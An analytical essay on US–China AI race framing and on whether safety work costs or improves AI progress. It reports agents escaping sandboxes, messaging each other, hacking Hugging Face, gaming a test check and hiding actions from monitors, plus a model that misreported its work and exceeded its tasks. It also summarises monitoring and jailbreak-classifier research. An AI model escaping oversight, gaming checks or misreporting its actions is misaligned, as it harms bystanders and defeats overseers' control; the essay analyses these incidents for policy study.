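A state that is ahead can use some of its lead to be more careful and still finish first. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is the best-known argument for doing so. In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

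He proposes that outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He claims this would gain time without giving up America's lead.

As Bauschard reports the argument, the democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei fears that if they slowed further, those projects would take the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding and, if nothing went wrong, could dominate the democracies militarily.

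The American lead looks too short for the year or two of caution he wants. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he estimates in his sequel that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. So he also wants to lengthen the lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists his measures: restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping smuggling and remote access to data centres, and preventing the theft of weights. He thinks these could widen the lead over the next three to five years. But he also expects that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm could be capable of taking over the internet, so much of the extra time might come too late.

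The New Indian Express objects that Amodei is asking America to slow down and pull ahead at the same time. It cites a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader can pause and the laggard then sprint to catch up. In that model, cutting off the laggard's chips does not end the sprint, but greater fear of a catastrophe does. By the newspaper's count, Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

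His limit may be stricter than it needs to be, because a slower America would also slow China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes this point, and ChinaTalk works it through. Chinese companies follow American ones as a cyclist rides in another's slipstream, by distilling their models, reading their research, hiring people who know their methods or simply waiting for good training data to get cheaper. Let L be the lead, s the length of an American slowdown, and f the share of that slowdown which passes on to China. The lead that remains is:

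L − (1 − f) · s

Amodei's limit assumes that f is zero, meaning that none of the slowdown passes on to China. With a lead of seven months, a six-month slowdown would leave one month. If half of the slowdown passed on to China, it would leave four. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute, or on the use of AI in AI research, would cut a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. If companies only delayed the release of finished models, f would be close to one and the gap might not shrink at all. But that delay would not reduce dangers inside the laboratory, where the models would keep improving.

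Better security reduces f, because China's progress no longer depends on when American models appear if it cannot copy them. Anthropic says that its new defences seem to have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow at all, so a six-month slowdown would still leave America seven or eight months ahead, compared with four in the earlier example.

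Lifland rejects the budget for a different reason. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. He would have America resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei therefore differ mainly over how long alignment will take, which neither can know. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Kumari reports that Amodei would accept an agreement with China only if it had strong verification or was narrow enough that cheating would bring no existential military advantage.

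### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Anthropic had already applied similar reasoning to itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, originally committed the company to pause if the models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

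The policy concerns the company's lead, while Amodei's later essay concerns the country's. The difference matters a great deal in practice because, by his account, American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company in that position seldom has a significant lead to give up, and one in second place never does. The condition also permits the least caution when the race is closest, which is when everyone is most tempted to cut corners.

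American companies would ease the problem by slowing down together. None would fall behind another, and the slowdown could last as long as the country's lead over China, rather than being limited by each company's much smaller lead. Antitrust law may be an obstacle, and Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

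Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also barred itself from using new frontier models for research on future models' capabilities for 14 days, and La Nación reports that it moved more than 100 employees from capability work to alignment and security. No rival was obliged to follow, and Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

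Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run is delayed. He considers that estimate slightly low. Opponents who count every week of delay as a week of lost lead therefore overstate the loss. The result also suggests that the six weeks would not add much safety.

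### Why low cost is easier to defend

The claim that safety costs little is more modest than the claim that safety wins, because it can be true without any gain over a rival. Its advocates can concede every doubtful figure and still be right, as Alexander did when he multiplied the cost of testing by ten. The claim doesn't depend on whether alignment makes models better at their work or whether China copies the results. Copying would cancel the gain that AE Studio promises, but it wouldn't change the cost of a safety test.

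Advocates have to prove the modest claim again for each new demand, and it fails for some of them. They also need some other reason to want safety. Alexander argues that governments overreact to disasters, so rules that halved the chance of one would probably be worth 1 per cent of training costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, endorses a similar answer from Amodei, that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. A senator who is even slightly afraid of an AI disaster can accept that bargain, but Trump, who expects no such disaster, would see no benefit from spending the 1 per cent.

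## The case against arguing in terms of a race

An adviser who tells a minister that safe AI will beat China also implies that beating China is what matters. Critics of race language worry that if safety research turns out to slow AI down, or China copies it, the minister will lose the reason to fund it but still believe in the race. Opponents of safety rules start from the same belief, so the adviser will have made the minister easier for them to persuade.

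### Talk of a race and an actual race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper in 2017, the year China's government announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. They treat talk of a race as a danger separate from those of an actual race. Talk can do harm even when nobody is racing, because officials who believe that a rival is rushing have a reason to rush too. A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs argued that the mere perception of a race would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems, and that this, rather than falling behind, was the real danger for any country. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, uses Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's phrase "politics of fear" to describe what produces and sustains such talk.

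An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and can make conflict between states more likely. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh asks what would happen if somebody won, since a race to AGI might have only one winner.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that encourage collaboration and responsible progress. The slides describe an ideal in which AGI is a safe, globally cooperative venture and people everywhere are convinced they will share the benefits. The slides also suggest working out models for a joint development project and a worldwide agreement on benefits. These ideas don't give a minister who only wants to beat China any reason to act.

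The two authors thought race talk had some basis, since research groups were competing for a small pool of skilled people. This competition makes the harm from race talk hard to isolate, because a company that skips a safety test might have skipped it under ordinary competitive pressure even if nobody had mentioned China.

### A race that is dangerous to win

In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied in *The Manhattan Trap* by granting, for the sake of argument, two assumptions held by those who favour a race, applied to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their survival. The military assumption is demanding, because superintelligence would have to arrive in a sudden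 leap, before rivals could catch up or interrupt its development, and would have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

If all that is true, a rival that sees America getting close has reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before America finishes. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid that risk. China might not realise what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. America might hide its progress, which they consider unlikely in a project that needs so much energy and so many chips. Or China might think it could win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for caution.

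The leap also makes it harder to keep control of the AI, because researchers would have very little time to replace methods that no longer worked. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the army of its own country. Even if it obeyed, the few people in charge of it could stage a coup, because they would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

Alignment would reduce only some of this danger. It might make an attack more likely, because a rival that believes America can control a superintelligence has to expect America to use it. Obedience would not prevent a coup either. Katzke and Futerman want a system that refuses unlawful orders, as soldiers should, but the adviser promised the minister a system that follows them.

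They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, a game in which each side would rather hold back, but only if the other does too. The numbers below are theirs, rearranged so that America's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **America races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, America gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. In this game, each side would want to keep a promise to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, such a promise would be worthless because each side would do better by racing whatever the other did.

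The table also shows how much trust America would need. Let p be the chance, in America's estimate, that China holds back. Holding back is the better choice when:

10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9

On these illustrative numbers, an 11 per cent chance of Chinese restraint would therefore be enough. But a state that dreads being at its rival's mercy would score that outcome far below zero. At −80, America would need to be 91 per cent sure of Chinese restraint. If America thought it could win safely, it might score racing alone at 12, which would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. An adviser who convinces Washington that alignment will bring victory pushes it towards thinking it can win safely.

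Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. America sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If America considers the two outcomes equally bad, it races. A treaty would persuade it not to race only by cutting the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

They rely on inspection for that, and they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is plausible for a secret state laboratory, but less so for companies that build frontier models to sell them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) points to another obstacle, China's consistent history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. The comparison is imperfect, because cheating on a trade agreement doesn't endanger the cheat's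 survival, but a president trying to estimate p would still consider that history.

In a collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, Kreps doubts that delay is safer. She argues that the danger comes largely from the long period before AGI when nobody knows how close anyone is to building it, so faster development could make relations more stable. But inspections would also reduce that uncertainty, without giving up the time needed for safety work.

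Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, questions the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. He thinks this is far from obvious, and if it is false, winning is worth less than the racers suppose. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, say that the more ordinary aim of staying somewhat ahead in technology need not involve a race to superintelligence. Their objection to racing is therefore strong against Aschenbrenner's later essays but weak against an adviser who wants missile batteries to identify aircraft correctly.

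### How companies sold the race

Many officials who want to win the AI race have never studied game theory. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies encouraged the idea of a race. The article draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not an independent test of his earlier warning.

Its evidence consists mostly of what companies said and what they stood to gain:

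- In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
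- In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full page in the *Washington Post* to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War". His company had received a $249 million defence deal in 2022.
- OpenAI's advice on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

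This shows that companies used the story when it suited them, but not that it changed policy. The Pentagon more than doubled its request for AI money between 2021 and 2024, but it had its own reasons to worry about China. Andreessen's account is closer to evidence of an effect. According to Responsible Statecraft, he says that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their stance when he brings up China, though he is not a neutral judge of his own persuasiveness. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, a co-author of the forthcoming paper, reasons more carefully that experienced lobbyists would not keep talking about China if it didn't work.

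The change from the Biden to the Trump administration is more worrying for advocates of safety. Some of the people and institutions behind Biden's chip controls had long been concerned with catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on such risks, funded two of the think tanks that shaped his policy and is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Biden's officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently, so they restricted China's access to chips. Trump's officials kept the idea of a race but revoked Biden's order on AI, and some wanted to sell more chips abroad so that the world would run on American technology.

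An adviser can use the race with China to justify safety measures, but has no say over what the next official will use it to justify. Anthropic and Nvidia still make opposite demands about chip exports, and each says its position would help beat China. People with other plans also have more money. A political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it says would help China gain global AI superiority.

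### Rules as a handicap

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines how the idea of an AI race affects regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. His starkest example is a proposed ten-year ban on American states' AI laws. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban, but Congress did not enact it, so the argument does not always succeed.

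Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, questions whether deregulation produces the lasting lead its supporters promise. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a gap in scores can narrow while one side still reaches new capabilities first, as America does by Epoch's estimate. If capabilities do spread as fast as Abiri says, alignment techniques probably spread too, which would make AE Studio's "lasting technological dominance" less likely.

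He also argues that good rules can speed innovation up, and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Tesla is American and BYD is Chinese, so the example doesn't show a state gaining on its rival. But a research review he cites finds that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That finding is better support for Alexander's claim that safety costs little than for any promise of an advantage.

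Abiri's argument from security is stronger. Without rules, he expects more cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation, then AI that helps small groups make biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. Whatever China does, American rules can protect Americans from terrorists using American models, though not from those using Chinese ones. A minister who cares about national power can accept this argument, because Abiri asks them only to recognize that unregulated AI endangers their own country, not to stop competing.

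### What "safety" comes to mean

A government can also keep using the word "safety" while lowering the standard it refers to. Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, call this "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They blame both AI companies and organisations devoted to AI safety.

In older fields, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a technology, and engineers must then show that a particular system stays below that threshold. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, formalised this approach for nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. Engineers today also use four "safety integrity levels", which range from the loosest, where a protective system may fail at most once in every ten times it is needed, to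 the strictest, where it may fail at most once in 10,000.

No public body has set such thresholds for AI, so companies choose their own. Khlaaf and Myers West show how familiar terms have changed along the way:

| Term | In safety engineering | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, the environment or critical assets, even when it works as intended | Steering a model towards human goals, or stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading |
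| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting | In Google DeepMind's framework, a basis for setting a target; elsewhere, support for a claim that a model won't cause large-scale catastrophe |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one | Probing a model for harmful outputs |

An officer who hears that a model has a "safety case" may assume that it meets the military standard and approve it. Khlaaf and Myers West say that the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was meant to work out how to evaluate such models, tested general capabilities instead of applying traditional defence practices. The Pentagon followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Khlaaf and Myers West also quote Vice President JD Vance, who said the AI future would be won by building things such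 as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety", although the reliability of power plants depends in large part on safety engineering.

They are convincing about the lower standards but less so about the cause. Starr's methods came out of a real arms race, so rivalry alone does not force anyone to abandon thresholds. A general-purpose model is also hard to test in the old way because it has no single use, which would be true even if China had no AI.

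They also do not reject the idea that safety brings strength. They warn that weak thresholds may put the American military at a disadvantage against China, which is another way of arguing that reliability is an advantage. An adviser could address much of their criticism and still talk about China by asking for a maximum failure rate in a specific task instead of for "safety".

### The advocates' reply

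Advocates answer that officials were thinking in terms of a race long before the adviser arrived. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reports that one of Trump's first acts on returning to office was to order his government to sustain America's "global AI dominance". The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes Representative John Moolenaar telling a hearing that a "decisive lead" was essential. An adviser who begins by telling such officials that there is no race may never get to discuss safety with them.

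Rejecting the race frame can draw political attacks. Capelouto (2026) reports in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that allies of the tech industry attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's "existential threat" with two Chinese scholars. The head of one industry-funded group said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. AE Studio had a much warmer reception when it talked about technological supremacy.

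Safety advocates are among the few people whom officials expect to question the race. If they also say that America must win it, sceptical officials will hear the opposing view from fewer people. Advocates can reply that one more adviser talking about China makes little difference when companies are spending millions on the same message. That is probably true of the amount of talk, but it doesn't address the loss of dissent.

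An adviser can also accept that states compete without accepting that the competition has a finish line. Lawfare published an argument that American superiority in AI is useful at the margin but does not justify abandoning ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the advantage comes from using AI well throughout the economy, since several new Chinese models perform within a few per cent of leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. An adviser who takes this view can still recommend reliability, on the grounds that unreliable AI is hard to use widely, without telling the minister that coming second would be ruinous.

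### What would settle it

The two sides disagree about how the same words affect listeners, and existing evidence can't settle the question. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 statements that framed AI as a matter of American security. Such a study can show how speakers justify exceptional measures, but not what their listeners would have supported without that framing.

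A better experiment would give some officials a case for safety that mentions China and give others the same case without the mention. It would then ask both groups whether they support funding safety research, delaying a dangerous model, and negotiating with Beijing. If mentioning China raised support for research but lowered support for delay or negotiation, the result would support the advocates' claim about reliability and the critics' claim about restraint. Researchers would also have to repeat the questions months later, since the critics predict that belief in the race will outlast interest in safety.

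The case against race talk also depends on whether China is already racing to build AGI. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. If China is not yet racing, American talk of a race could help to start one. One participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that America's declared race for "global dominance" had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The case would be much weaker if Beijing began gathering its chips into a single AGI project.

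## Whether safety work improves AI systems or slows them

When an adviser tells a minister that safe AI is better AI, engineers can test that claim. AI companies have published much of the evidence. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic found that training models to behave well could also make them more useful. In 2026, both companies had to stop training some models because those models or similar ones had broken into other people's systems.

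### What feedback training did in 2022

RLHF, AE Studio's main example, works in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train a language model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer.
3. The language model answers many more requests and the reward model scores the answers. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

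During the third step, a penalty keeps the model from drifting far from where it started, because it might otherwise learn strange answers that fool the reward model. For a request x and an answer y, training tries to increase:

r(x, y) − λ · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π and π₀ are the probabilities of that answer under the current and original models, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Safety and usefulness both enter through r, with no separate term for safety, so if the people ranking answers prefer helpful ones to cautious ones, the model will learn to be helpful.

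Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, more than 100 times as many. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train the original GPT-3.

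However, the trained models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in recovered most of the loss. The trained model produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the researchers asked for respectful answers, but more when they asked for toxic text, because training had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

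Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in the same year that the alignment tax depended on model size. Feedback training made their small models worse at standard language tests, but their two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better when given no worked examples. Anthropic based its remark that alignment work enhances large models on this result. The finding supports the performance route for reliability, at least in models that were weak by today's standards.

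### Four of AE Studio's ten studies

AE Studio cites ten more recent papers as evidence that safety techniques improve performance, but four of them show that it uses the word "safety" loosely.

In *Aligner* (2024), Ji and colleagues at Peking University trained a small model to rewrite larger models' answers. Across 11 models, the rewriting improved helpfulness by an average of 69 per cent and harmlessness by 24 per cent on their measures. AE Studio needs this kind of evidence, although judges comparing two answers may prefer a polished rewrite even when the underlying model is no more capable.

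In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues also measure both alignment and ability, but they start from the finding that RLHF makes models forget some of what they knew. Of the remedies they tested, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise between alignment and lost ability. The paper shows that RLHF can reduce a model's abilities and that developers can make this loss smaller.

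The other two papers measure only capability. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains a model to criticise flawed solutions instead of copying correct ones, and reports better scores on mathematics tests. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) has a model generate many candidate plans, then combine and refine the best ones, and reports much better results on tasks such as planning a trip. Neither tests whether the model deceives people, refuses dangerous requests or stays within its instructions, so a government could fund both kinds of work and get a more capable model that is no safer.

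These papers support the claim that some techniques invented for alignment, or similar ones, make models better at their tasks. They don't show that a state that spends more on safety than its rival will have better AI, because none of them compares developers with different safety budgets.

### What determines the size of the tax

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager give a simple way to express the disagreement. In their model, a developer divides its computing between performance and safety. Performance p and safety s then depend on how much it spends on each:

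p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing that go to performance and safety, while A, B, α and β describe how productive that computing is. Theta (θ) describes how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. The safety tax is large if θ is high and small or absent if θ is zero or negative. Self-driving cars might have little or no safety tax, because few people would buy one that performed well but crashed.

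Suppose that α and β are both one half, the values in one of Jensen and colleagues' examples. To double performance, the developer needs four times as much computing for it. How much more it must spend on safety, just to remain as safe as before, depends on θ:

| Value of θ | Safety computing needed when performance doubles |
|---|---|
| −1 | a quarter as much |
| 0 | the same amount |
| 1 | four times as much |
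| 2 | sixteen times as much |

AE Studio expects θ to be low, while those who say safety work means losing the lead expect it to be high. The equations don't settle who is right, and θ may vary with the kind of work and the level of capability. For example, learning to follow instructions may make a model both safer and better, but a later model that can break out of its test environment needs safeguards that the earlier one did not.

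### Measured costs of safeguards

One of the clearest measurements concerns misuse classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for signs of harmful activity, such as an attempt to make a chemical weapon. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their classifiers cut the success rate of artificially generated attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also reported that the classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent and made it refuse an additional 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests.

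Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) then cut the computation required fortyfold compared with a simpler design of the same kind, and refused only about 5 requests in 10,000. This tax fell quickly once engineers worked on it, which supports AE Studio's comparison with solar power. But it never became negative, because the classifiers don't improve the model's answers, and the state that runs them gets a model that refuses slightly more requests.

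Training a model to refuse harmful requests can reduce its performance much more. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) tested this on a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Training it to refuse harmful requests outright almost eliminated harmful answers, but lowered its average score on reasoning tests by roughly 30 percentage points. Training it on safe answers that included the reasoning lowered the score by only about 7 points, but eliminated only about half of the harmful answers. The safety training used small sets of examples and came after the model had learned to reason, so these figures show how much a crude method can reduce performance, and a large company would probably do better.

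Monitoring takes more computing than the newer classifiers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's own models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the models it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks.

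That 20 per cent is ten times the 2 per cent Alexander allowed, but his figure is a share of the whole cost of training, and OpenAI monitors only part of its work. Even a 20 per cent rise in the whole cost would shorten America's lead by less than a month. The added computing cost is therefore not alarming. Lost time is the bigger worry, and the best evidence on this comes from OpenAI's troubles in 2026.

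### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had relaxed their usual safeguards and put them in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never meant to release.

The test, ExploitGym, contained 898 problems. In each one, an agent had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. There were 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents seldom gave up on these, and some tried increasingly risky ways to find answers.

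The behaviour had started during training. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents on the server that supplied software to the sandboxes. By 26 May, an agent had used the same server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people in charge of the later response did not know how serious it was. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. Engineers rebuilt it and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found a new way to exchange messages.

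From 11 July, agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to take control of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. That day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services.

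The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. Most already had the right flag, which was easy to work out from published code. But they had read that the test also checked whether an agent had exploited the intended flaw, so they kept attacking for days to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

This is good evidence for the performance route. A commander who gave such agents a task would have got days of wasted effort, a broken server and an attack on a bystander. Their skill at hacking made the result worse. OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced it. A developer that rewards cheating learns less from its own test scores, because it can't tell whether a high score reflects skill at the task or skill at fooling the test.

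CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Better isolation could have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but they would still have spent their time looking for a way out.

### The pauses

OpenAI stopped work on several of its models after the break-in. It also had a separate reason to slow down. On 7 August, it announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to attack well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Astra played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the company restarted its largest training run. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models after incidents of its own.

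OpenAI paused again in the autumn. On 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to be offline used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The company resumed training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

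| What stopped | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | after the July break-in | two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | still on hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August | at least ten days |
| Anthropic's training of some unreleased models | summer 2026 | several weeks |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |

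OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days, or about an eighth of a seven-month American lead. That overstates the loss, because other research continued, as it did during Anthropic's six-week delay. But the table also leaves out the effects of the new isolation requirements, which OpenAI says brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, many tasks involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

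### Whether poor safety or safety measures cost the time

Kenneth Rogoff, an economist at Harvard, wrote in The Korea Times that the break-in should warn Washington and Beijing against putting speed before safety. An opponent of safety rules could reply that the hack itself stopped very little of OpenAI's work, and that the company lost weeks because it chose to pause.

Both are partly right, because the delay had several causes, including poor safety. OpenAI spent some of the time on an emergency, in which it stopped many tasks at once and then checked them one by one to see which could safely resume. It could probably have avoided much of this work if it had acted on what its team saw in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

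Building stronger sandboxes would have taken OpenAI time whenever it did the work. The break-in forced it to do that work all at once, which might have been more disruptive than doing it earlier.

Some drawbacks of safety measures will continue. OpenAI still has to pay for monitoring, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without any internet access. A model that never practises on the live internet may be worse at using it, and counting the days lost to pauses would not capture this. A company that cared less about safety could avoid these drawbacks until something went wrong.

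The September pause is a better example of the benefits of security work. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its own research systems. Business Standard quotes the company as saying that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one" of the services it had left connected. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. A foreign intelligence service could have used such weaknesses to steal model weights, so the 11-day pause also protected the American lead from theft. The same newspaper reports that outside reviewers had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The company says it has fixed the problem.

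Stopping a run has also become faster. OpenAI said on 18 November that it could now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. If that works in practice, a future incident should do less damage and may need a shorter pause.

### GPT-6 Astra and permission to release

On the permission route, safety work should get a model released sooner than it otherwise would be. GPT-6 Astra is the closest thing to a test of this in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then judged them good enough for release.

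It also measured an improvement in behaviour, by rebuilding the hardest ExploitGym problems with tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of the problems honestly. Astra was also much better at hacking than Sol, so a developer can improve obedience and capability in the same model. The test can't show that either improvement caused the other, because many things changed between the two models.

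The result may not hold in other tests either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its simulations, according to Mint. OpenAI had modelled its own test on a known incident, and known failures are the easiest to train away.

OpenAI largely gave itself permission in this case, since it set the threshold, ran many of the tests and decided when Astra had passed. Aschenbrenner expected an alarmed society to obstruct the developer, but a company bound only by its own rules can relax them more freely. The episode still supports his claim that capability alone may not be enough to get a model into use.

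At first, only a small group of testers could use the released model's most advanced hacking skills. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. It does not report how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work, so readers cannot tell how much useful work was lost for that gain.

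### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

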